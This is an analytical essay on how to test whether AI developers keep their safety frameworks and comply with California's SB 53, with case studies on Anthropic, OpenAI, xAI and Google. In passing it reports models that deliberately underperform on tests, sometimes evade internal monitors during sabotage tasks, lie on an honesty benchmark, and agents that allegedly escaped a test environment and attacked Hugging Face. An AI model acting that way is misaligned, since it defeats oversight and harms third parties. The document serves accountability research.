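A large developer may have more than one safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each publish a voluntary policy and a separate document to satisfy the law. Researchers need the legal document to study whether a company obeys California's SB 53, and the voluntary one to study whether it keeps the promises it is known for. A voluntary policy can still contain formal rules, because a company can declare a rule binding on itself without any law requiring it. Researchers should choose which document to use before looking at the company's conduct, so that a preferred result can't influence the choice.

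Whether a developer followed its safety policy can depend on which version of the policy is used. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. The evaluations were late under the rule in force at the time, but would have been almost three months early under the new one.

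Finding the right version of a policy can be hard because developers sometimes edit it without notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected all 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks that could still be retrieved. In nine cases, a developer had changed the text of a file without changing its web address or version label, and two of those edits materially changed a commitment. Two people could therefore hold different documents with the same name. Zhu stored each file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and a compliance study should do the same. It should also record the date of every decision it examines. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, so two decisions made a few weeks apart can fall under different rules.

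### Pulling out the commitments

Zhu counts any statement that commits a developer to a practice as a commitment, at any strength from "must" to "may". A present-tense sentence, such as "we test every model before release", counts at full strength because policies often express standing promises that way. Zhu also separates list items that are part of a promise from those that only illustrate it. If a company promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks, cyberattacks are part of the promise, and dropping them changes it. Cyberattacks mentioned "for example" are only an illustration, so the promise would be the same without them.

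Those rules suit Zhu's purpose, which was to see how promises change between versions. A study of compliance needs stricter ones, because a developer cannot violate a statement that it "may" do something. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses a finer scale, separating what the policy allows, encourages, requests and demands. According to this analysis, OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, demands it for none, and allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation. If that is right, releasing a model against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group would not break the framework, and a tester would be wrong to score it as a breach.

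The size of the unit also affects the result. Zhu calculated that a reader could not fully identify 64% of material changes to frameworks from the developer's own account of the revision when counting individual commitments, and 49% when counting whole sections. The choice of unit can affect a compliance rate in the same way. If a policy lists twenty things that a report must contain and the company never publishes the report, a tester could record one failure or twenty. Recording one is better, because staff made one omission.

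Zhu had language models repeat the coding, and they mostly agreed with one another on which changes were material. But every repeat began from the same list of commitments, so their agreement is little evidence that another reader would have drawn up the same list. No human coded independently of Zhu. In a compliance study, two people should independently extract the commitments and publish the cases on which they differed.

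### The five parts of a commitment

Each commitment then goes into a standard form with five parts:

- the trigger, the event that makes the rule apply and so creates a decision occasion
- the responsible person, who has to act or see that others do
- the required act
- the deadline
- the trace, the record that the act should leave behind

The trigger and the actor are also among the six features that Zhu checks to decide whether a revision has changed a commitment. The deadline and the trace matter more for testing conduct, because an investigator needs them to know when to look and what to look for.

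Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides a real case. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Under one of its commitments, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it determines that a model it uses internally poses certain risks on a new scale. These are risks from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and from AI automating research and development.

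| Part | Anthropic's commitment on internal models |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose such risks, and that they significantly exceed those of every model whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| Responsible person | The clause names nobody; the policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing it as a whole |
| Required act | Publish an analysis of the model's relevant risks |
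| Deadline | 30 days after the determination |
| Trace | The published analysis and its date; inside the company, a dated record of the determination |

The deadline runs from an internal determination that the clause does not require Anthropic to announce. If Anthropic made the determination on 1 September, publishing on 28 September would meet the deadline and publishing on 5 October would miss it. An outsider sees only the publication date and cannot tell from that whether the company met the deadline.

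More seriously, the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. If nobody at the company ever asked whether a new model met the description, the 30-day period would never begin, and a test of that deadline would find no violation. An investigator with inside access should therefore also check whether and when anyone considered the question for each model in internal use, and record the answers in a separate column, because a late determination doesn't break the clause as written. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports provide a partial check, since the policy requires them to review decisions to use such models internally between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on the review before internal use.

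Version 3.3 changed Anthropic's approach to these analyses on 26 May 2026, so a determination made on 20 May has to be tested against the wording of version 3.2.

Filling in the form also exposes weak wording. The trigger above depends on the word "significantly" without giving a number. Google DeepMind once described one of its thresholds as AI development "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but Zhu found that a later version had replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", which leaves testers without even a rough figure to compare progress with. A rule can also lack a standard for the act itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines promises that 16 companies made to the US government and concludes that none of the promises specified what would count as satisfactory conduct.

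### How much of a policy can be tested

A statement in a safety policy is testable if it describes an act that someone with access to the company's records could mark as done or not done. A statement of intention describes what the company hopes, expects, aims or may choose to do. Much of any policy is neither, because it defines terms or gives reasons.

Sorting version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy in this way gives a rough idea of the proportions. The count below is limited to the three sections on the company's own duties, which cover its safety goals, Risk Reports and governance. It treats each sentence or list item as one unit and leaves out headings, footnotes and phrases that introduce lists.

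| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testable commitment | 81 | 69% |
| Statement of intention | 14 | 12% |
| Definition, explanation or other | 22 | 19% |

These figures come from a single reading by one coder, and another coder would classify some items differently. The count excludes the policy's industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally, and an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. Including the recommendations would lower the testable share considerably.

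The 69% of commitments that can be tested mostly concern documents and procedures, so the share can be this high even if the policy is as weak as critics say. Twenty of them specify what a Risk Report must contain, and others cover who reviews it, who approves it and how many employees may read it. None of the 81 sets a test result at which the company must hold a model back, so the company could meet all of them and still release a model that worried its own safety staff. Only eight contain a specific deadline or interval, such as a report every three to six months or a quarterly update to the board. Many of the rest need no date because they apply whenever a report comes out, but a few rely on words like "promptly" and "regularly".

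A statement can be testable without being binding. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents the policy describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that some of these goals are very testable. One, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that found ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and specified which report would be used to judge whether it had succeeded. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. By contrast, a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards may be binding but almost impossible to test. Goals like the one on the roadmap deserve a separate score, because including them in the compliance rate would count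 a missed goal as a violation of the policy.

### Three ways to score a commitment

Even a well-worded commitment can leave a reviewer unsure what to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out three options for an outside reviewer.

The simplest option is to use the framework as written and grade the developer on each commitment, either as pass or fail or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap, and the results are easy for the public to follow because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the published policy. But where a sentence is vague, the grade depends heavily on the reviewer's interpretation. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become a box-ticking exercise when commitments are so vague that they cover a wide range of behaviour.

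Another option is to translate the framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The company, or a firm it hires, first writes down the objective behind a commitment. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after the model's release. They list five hypothetical controls for it: two named people who monitor the safety case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. Finance and technology companies already work this way, so there are standards and experienced staff to draw on. Engineers may also find a control easier to follow than a general promise, and a missing control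 shows what needs fixing. But controls cost money to design, and rigid ones can make it harder to respond to new risks.

The remaining option is to translate the framework into processes and rate their maturity. Homewood and colleagues describe a five-level scale, from "reactive", where staff act inconsistently and without a formal process, to "optimized". The reviewer compares each process with a target, often the middle level, "defined and managed". Maturity ratings can describe complicated work, such as forecasting when models will reach a dangerous capability, for which a yes-or-no answer would give little information. They also encourage the company to keep improving between reviews. But they are expensive, and reviewers rarely use them to judge compliance. Homewood and colleagues conclude that this approach probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

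The same facts can produce three different results. Suppose a developer has four of the five controls in place and has never held the quarterly threat review.

| Method | What the reviewer checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework as written | Whether the safety case stayed accurate | Pass, partial or fail, depending on the reviewer |
| Controls | Whether each of the five measures is present | 4 out of 5 |
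| Process maturity | How consistently staff carry out the whole process | Possibly level 2, below the target of 3 |

Controls are the best fit for measuring the gap between rules and practice, but they need some adjustment because a company can have a control and fail to use it. For example, a company may have a calendar template and a named organiser for a meeting after each release, but not have held the meeting after three of the last ten releases. Marking the control as present would hide those three failures, so a tester should count the releases and check whether the meeting took place after each one.

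The other adjustment is needed because a company that writes its own controls may choose measures that it already has or that require less than the original promise. All five controls could be in place while the safety case was badly out of date. The tester should therefore publish each control beside the sentence it came from, so that readers can judge the translation. The tester should also keep a commitment's original wording wherever the five parts are already clear, as they are in Anthropic's rule about publishing within 30 days.

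Reviewers will soon have to make these choices. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to commissioning a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy does not specify which of the three methods the reviewer should use.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's system card, which described its safety testing, OpenAI said it was treating a launch as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards". Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore California's new law.

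According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

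OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the critics had misread it. It said the extra safeguards apply only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. It based this on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, and had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

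The two sides agree on what the rule requires and that it must be done before release, but they disagree about what triggers the rule. That disagreement is enough to change the score. Suppose a tester has examined nine other occasions and found that OpenAI did what its framework required each time.

| Reading | Trigger | Occasions | Kept | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber rating | 10 | 9 | 90% |
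| OpenAI | High cyber rating together with long-range autonomy | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Under OpenAI's reading, the rule never applied to the release, so the release is left out of the calculation rather than counted as a success. Even leaving it out depends on accepting that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A tester who adopts OpenAI's wording but doubts its substitute tests cannot say whether the trigger occurred, and can only report that the rate is between 90% and 100%.

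OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two conditions differently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy without a definitive test for it. Both decisions may be defensible, but only the cautious one, on cybersecurity, added safeguards. A tester needs to decide in advance how to treat a condition that hasn't been definitively measured, and apply the same rule to both.

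Several outsiders thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said publicly that, from reading the documents, the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The article presents the Midas Project's side, and adds that page 29 of the system card acknowledges that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

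The timing counts against OpenAI more than the number of its critics does. The company published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model, so outside readers had no earlier notice of it. A developer that can decide what a rule means on the day it applies can never break that rule. A clarification should apply to later decisions, and a tester should judge the launch by the earlier text. If two independent readers who did not know what OpenAI had done disagreed about what triggers the rule, it would be fair to publish the rate under each reading. If internal documents showed that OpenAI's engineers had been applying the narrower reading for months, that would be evidence that staff shared an understanding the public could not see.

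The dispute would be different under the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May 2026. This is now OpenAI's official framework under California's law, although OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework divides cyber risk into three tiers but does not attach a particular set of safeguards to each. It calls for "appropriate safety mitigations" and bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI released a similar model today, a tester using this text would have no clause about misalignment safeguards to argue over. The tester would have to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate, and few investigators could prove that they were not.

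### Anthropic's two documents and the pause commitment

Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones shortly before California's law took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. It said the voluntary policy would reflect what it considered best practice, including where this went beyond or differed from the law. In version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense rather than the statutory one.

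These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, since the threat of fines gives a company a reason to promise less in the legal one. Gallagher objects that the law then enforces only the vague policy and not the detailed one. She says the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

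Zhu found that the compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the portal where it publishes them. A tester studying a decision from March 2026 could read Anthropic's description of what later changed but could not check that description against the rule in force at the time.

The division into two documents became more important on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place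 in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason, restated in version 3.4, is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also described the pressure it put on judgements about what models could do. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and the new Risk Reports do give outsiders more to read.

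The argument explains why a company might not want to be bound, but it also removes the commitment when competitors are close behind, which is when it would matter most. Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a commitment, in an appendix, to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and this delay lasts until its own safeguards match theirs. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

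Later versions did not restore the unconditional commitment. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which is a permission and not a duty. Versions 3.2 to 3.4 changed the arrangements for outside review, some thresholds and the contents of reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic restore the unconditional commitment.

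The pause commitment was one of many that changed. Zhu identified 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises, but it did not mention 27 of the changes. A tester who relied on the announcement to update a list of rules would therefore miss some changes. The only safe method is to extract the commitments again from each new version.

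To see how much depends on the policy's wording, suppose Anthropic released a very capable model before its safeguards were adequate, while several competitors with weak safeguards were close behind.

| Text used for the test | Does a rule require delay? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Yes | Breach |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No, because neither condition about competitors holds | Not counted |
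| Frontier Compliance Framework, on Gallagher's account | No binding safeguard attached to the risk tier | Not counted |

Only the oldest text is breached, though the model and the danger are the same in every row. A compliance rate for Anthropic that covers time before and after February 2026 should therefore show the two periods separately and list the deleted commitment between them.

The choice of version can also leave restraint uncounted. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down. Under version 2.2, withholding a model whose safeguards were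 inadequate would have counted as keeping a promise. Under version 3.4, it counts only if one of the conditions about competitors applied, because otherwise no rule required it. Law and Versteeg would have recorded it as overperformance, in a separate index.

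## What the public record can show about compliance

Once a rule has a clear trigger, act, deadline and trace, anyone can look for the trace. For rules that apply when a company releases a model, much of the evidence is public. The company announces a release date, publishes benchmark scores, and describes its safety tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card. An outsider can compare these with the framework in force on the release date.

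Critics have accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of departing from their own safety policies. The accusation against xAI is well supported and the one against OpenAI is partly supported, but public documents can't show whether the one against Google is true.

### Comparing a framework with a release

A tester starts by listing every release since the relevant version of the framework took effect. The list should include updates, previews and new modes, because a company may release a much stronger system under an old name. For each release, the tester decides whether it triggered the rule, then searches the system card for evidence that the company did what the rule required.

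Companies edit their cards after release, so the tester should save a copy on the first day. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September, adding caveats about its alignment tests, removing a chart and correcting its scores on a health benchmark. If a framework promises a result at launch and the company adds it three weeks later, a tester who reads only the latest version may not notice the missed deadline. OpenAI also warns in the card that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, which is a problem for any rule triggered by a large rise in performance.

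Each release gets one of four marks: the company kept the rule, broke it, did not trigger it, or left no public evidence either way. Missing evidence should count as a breach only if the rule required the company to publish it, because a company that promised only to run a test may have run it without publishing the result.

The company writes the card and has little reason to invent a score that breaks its own limit, so an unfavourable number there is strong evidence. A general assurance that a model is safe is much weaker evidence, because the company would probably give it even if the model were unsafe.

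### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under California's AI safety law, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September 2026 of violating the law at least three times that year. The article lists three releases since the framework came out: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards placed the model in a risk tier, from 1 to 3, for any of the four risks.

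OpenAI's written rule is less definite than Forlini's accusation implies. Forlini describes OpenAI as having committed to assign each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also undertakes to release details of its assessments at each launch, either in the system card or elsewhere, but does not expressly promise to publish the tier. It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

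The tester therefore has to check whether the cards give details of the assessments, even if they don't state a tier. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and for some risks a reader can translate the result into a tier.

| Risk | Nearest assessment in the GPT-6 Astra card | Can a reader infer the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework | Yes, probably tier 3 |
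| Weapons of mass destruction | Preparedness assessment of biological and chemical capabilities | Partly, because it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers exist | No |
| Loss of control | Tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model | No |

OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3's definition describes nearly the same ability, so readers lose little from the missing label. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary for the launch, also states the Critical rating prominently.

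Compliance is harder to assess for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, and Forlini writes that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four risks. Forlini's claim is true of the headings but understates what OpenAI published. The card's table of contents shows about fifty pages on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

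Those findings bear directly on the choice between tiers. A tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods" and does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert. OpenAI published much of the evidence a reader would want, but not its conclusion under the framework. Readers can learn that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evades monitors, but not whether OpenAI considers this reliable evasion or whether it compared the model with the tier 2 definition.

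OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. This explains why OpenAI rated the models under the older framework, but not why it defined tiers for loss of control in May and then published none for its next three releases.

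The system cards show that OpenAI did not publish the tiers there, but not that staff failed to assess them or that OpenAI broke an express promise to publish them. The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53, which requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise the results of the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under its framework. OpenAI probably failed that duty if it assessed loss of control and published the conclusion nowhere, and probably broke its framework if it never made the assessment. An outsider can't tell which happened, and OpenAI could still point to a report outside the system card.

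The accusation does not seem to have changed OpenAI's practice. No entry in the GPT-6 Astra card's change log up to 29 September mentions risk tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, again uses the Preparedness Framework's categories of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the case concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to pursue breaches of other statutes, so the heading does not rule out an argument based on SB 53. But it would be wrong to cite the suit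 as a finding, or even an official accusation, about the missing tiers.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 set an unusually clear limit on how often its models could lie on MASK, a test of honesty developed by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The test establishes a model's belief by asking it a neutral question, then pressures it to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a salesperson with a faulty product. An answer that contradicts the stated belief counts as a lie. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the rule barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

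A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%. The company did not dispute the figure but said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such a model, since it takes actions as well as answering questions.

Gallagher may be right about the danger, but a tester can assess compliance without settling that. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the tester should judge the release by the text already in force. On Gallagher's account, the framework's limit had no exemption for coding models before the release. The trigger, the score and the order of events are all public, and xAI's reply concerns only the scope of the rule, so on this evidence xAI broke it.

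xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but must mean dishonesty, because the article also describes the score as just below the limit. The company therefore kept the rule this time. The margin was smaller than the test can reliably measure. If a test has 1,000 questions and a model lies on 49% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit. The rule as Gallagher reports it has no safety margin, and a tester should score it by the published figure. A result that falls just inside a limit deserves a closer look, but by itself it is not evidence of manipulation.

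xAI also missed a deadline. At the Seoul summit, it had promised to publish a framework by early 2025. It published a draft that February, which Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. An outsider can check this kind of rule with nothing but a calendar, although someone has to judge whether a draft full of placeholders counts as a framework.

California could not have punished xAI for Grok Code Fast 1, because the state's law took effect four months after the release. No other regulator appears to have acted publicly over it. One breach and one narrow pass are too few to show how xAI usually behaves. A tester would need to apply the rule to every model xAI released while the rule was in force, including those nobody complained about.

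### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher argues that this update clearly met that condition. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

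The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the change a little, because the standard model doesn't reason for as long as Deep Think. Google had reported a score of 45.1% for the earlier version of Deep Think in November 2025, so the score still nearly doubled in three months. It would be hard to call this increase immaterial, although Google's rule gives no number for a "material" increase and one puzzle benchmark does not measure whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

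The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the update was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

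The inference is plausible because the timing and size of the improvement fit, but this evidence is indirect. Google might instead have improved how Deep Think searches for answers without replacing the underlying model. The two replies are compatible, since Google may have run extra tests as a precaution, though a company that considers its old evaluations sufficient has less reason to run new ones.

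Even if Gallagher is right about the model, Google may still have followed the quoted rule, which requires it to run evaluations but not to publish them. Google says it ran some, but no public document shows what they covered or when staff finished them. The right mark is therefore "no public evidence either way". An investigator with access could settle the matter quickly by comparing the dates on the test results with the release date.

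SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of an existing model, as well as when they release a new one. If the update was such a version, Google had to publish one on 12 February, regardless of any testing it had done in private. Google could therefore have broken state law while following its own rule, so a tester should record the two results separately. No regulator appears to have publicly taken up the case, and Gallagher's account of Google's replies comes from the group that made the accusation.

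### Scoring many companies at once

Other researchers have scored larger groups of companies. Their scores are useful, but they measure different things, and not all of them measure compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closest to measuring compliance. It covers 16 companies that signed eight commitments from 2023 onwards, such as testing models for dangers, securing them against theft, and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and scored what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The average for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

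A company with excellent security that never described it in public would score zero, so those zeros don't show that the 11 companies left their models unprotected. Companies have good reason to keep some security details private, which makes the method especially likely to understate compliance with this commitment. The other five companies must have averaged a little over half for the overall average to reach 17%, which suggests that companies can disclose something useful without giving much away. Because the study measures public evidence of compliance, it is partly a measure of disclosure. It also leaves out companies that never signed, such as xAI.

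In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed the adequacy of the texts of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on every criterion would still score only 52%.

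This method does not measure conduct, so a company that scores 35% might follow all of its framework or none of it. Stelling and colleagues found that one of the most common weaknesses was a lack of quantitative limits on acceptable risk. Adding such limits also makes a framework easier to test, as xAI discovered, so critics may catch a company in more breaches after it improves its text.

The overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index don't show whether a company's staff follow its rules, because they combine several kinds of measure. For the Winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including their frameworks, risk assessments, governance and how much they share with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and the other five D or lower. The Summer 2026 edition recommends that Anthropic restore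 its unconditional promise to pause. Because Anthropic has withdrawn that promise, the recommendation is about whether its policy is adequate rather than whether the company follows it.

| Scoring | What the researchers examined | Result | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Public evidence of conduct at 16 companies | Average about 53%, highest 83% | Compliance as far as companies disclose it |
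| Stelling and colleagues | Texts of 12 frameworks, on 65 criteria | 8% to 35% | Adequacy |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Texts, disclosures and practices at 8 companies | C+ at best | A mixture, with much weight on adequacy |

A company could improve its standing in the White House study by publishing a page about security measures it already had, and its score from Stelling and colleagues by rewriting its framework. Either change might be welcome, but neither requires engineers to work differently. A reader who wants evidence of compliance can still use the White House study if they look at the score for each commitment and check how much a company could reasonably have disclosed about it.

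### Launches as elections

All this evidence comes from documents that companies choose to publish, mostly around launches. Launches are formal, occasional and watched, like the fairly clean elections O'Donnell described in countries where officials often governed by informal rules the rest of the time. If the analogy holds, a company that follows its safety policy at launches may not follow it at other times.

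Most decisions that affect safety happen between launches. Staff choose what behaviour to reward in training, how closely to isolate a test environment, which safeguards to switch off for an evaluation, and which colleagues may use an unreleased model. They make these choices continually, and the developer doesn't publish a system card each time. OpenAI's legal framework covers its released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

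The attack on Hugging Face happened during this unwatched period. In a lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

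One objection in the complaint is that OpenAI gives its public models safeguards but deliberately removes them during experiments. Removing safeguards can be good practice in a test, because it shows what the model would do without them. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it ran its evaluations of unsafe responses this way for that reason. The relevant questions are whether the company had promised to contain such tests and whether it contained them. The answers depend on how staff configured and monitored the environment, which a system card for a later product does not document.

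Timing is equally hard to check from outside. In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to show OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI wrote in the September card that it introduced strict controls after the attack and "soon after" determined that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. It then strengthened the controls again and paused internal work that did not comply. The card gives no dates for these steps, so readers cannot tell whether staff acted within a day of recognising the danger, which would be evidence that they took the rule seriously, or carried on for weeks after they had reason to suspect it, which may have broken the rule.

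Launches are therefore a poor sample of a company's decisions, and publishing more system cards would not fix that. A tester who found perfect compliance at twenty launches would learn how the company behaves when it knows outsiders will look. Bad conduct at a launch is more informative, because a company that breaks a rule in public is unlikely to be stricter about it in private. Some launch rules also cover work done before the launch. A company can't honestly publish the result of a month-long test without running it, so a full and accurate card is at least evidence that staff did that testing.

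The comparison with elections probably makes the companies look more open to scrutiny than they are, because opposition parties can watch the voting and the count, while a developer's competitors can't watch its evaluations. The nearest equivalent is an outside evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo Research, which both tested GPT-6 Astra. They can report on the model they received, but they can't see how engineers handled the earlier versions.

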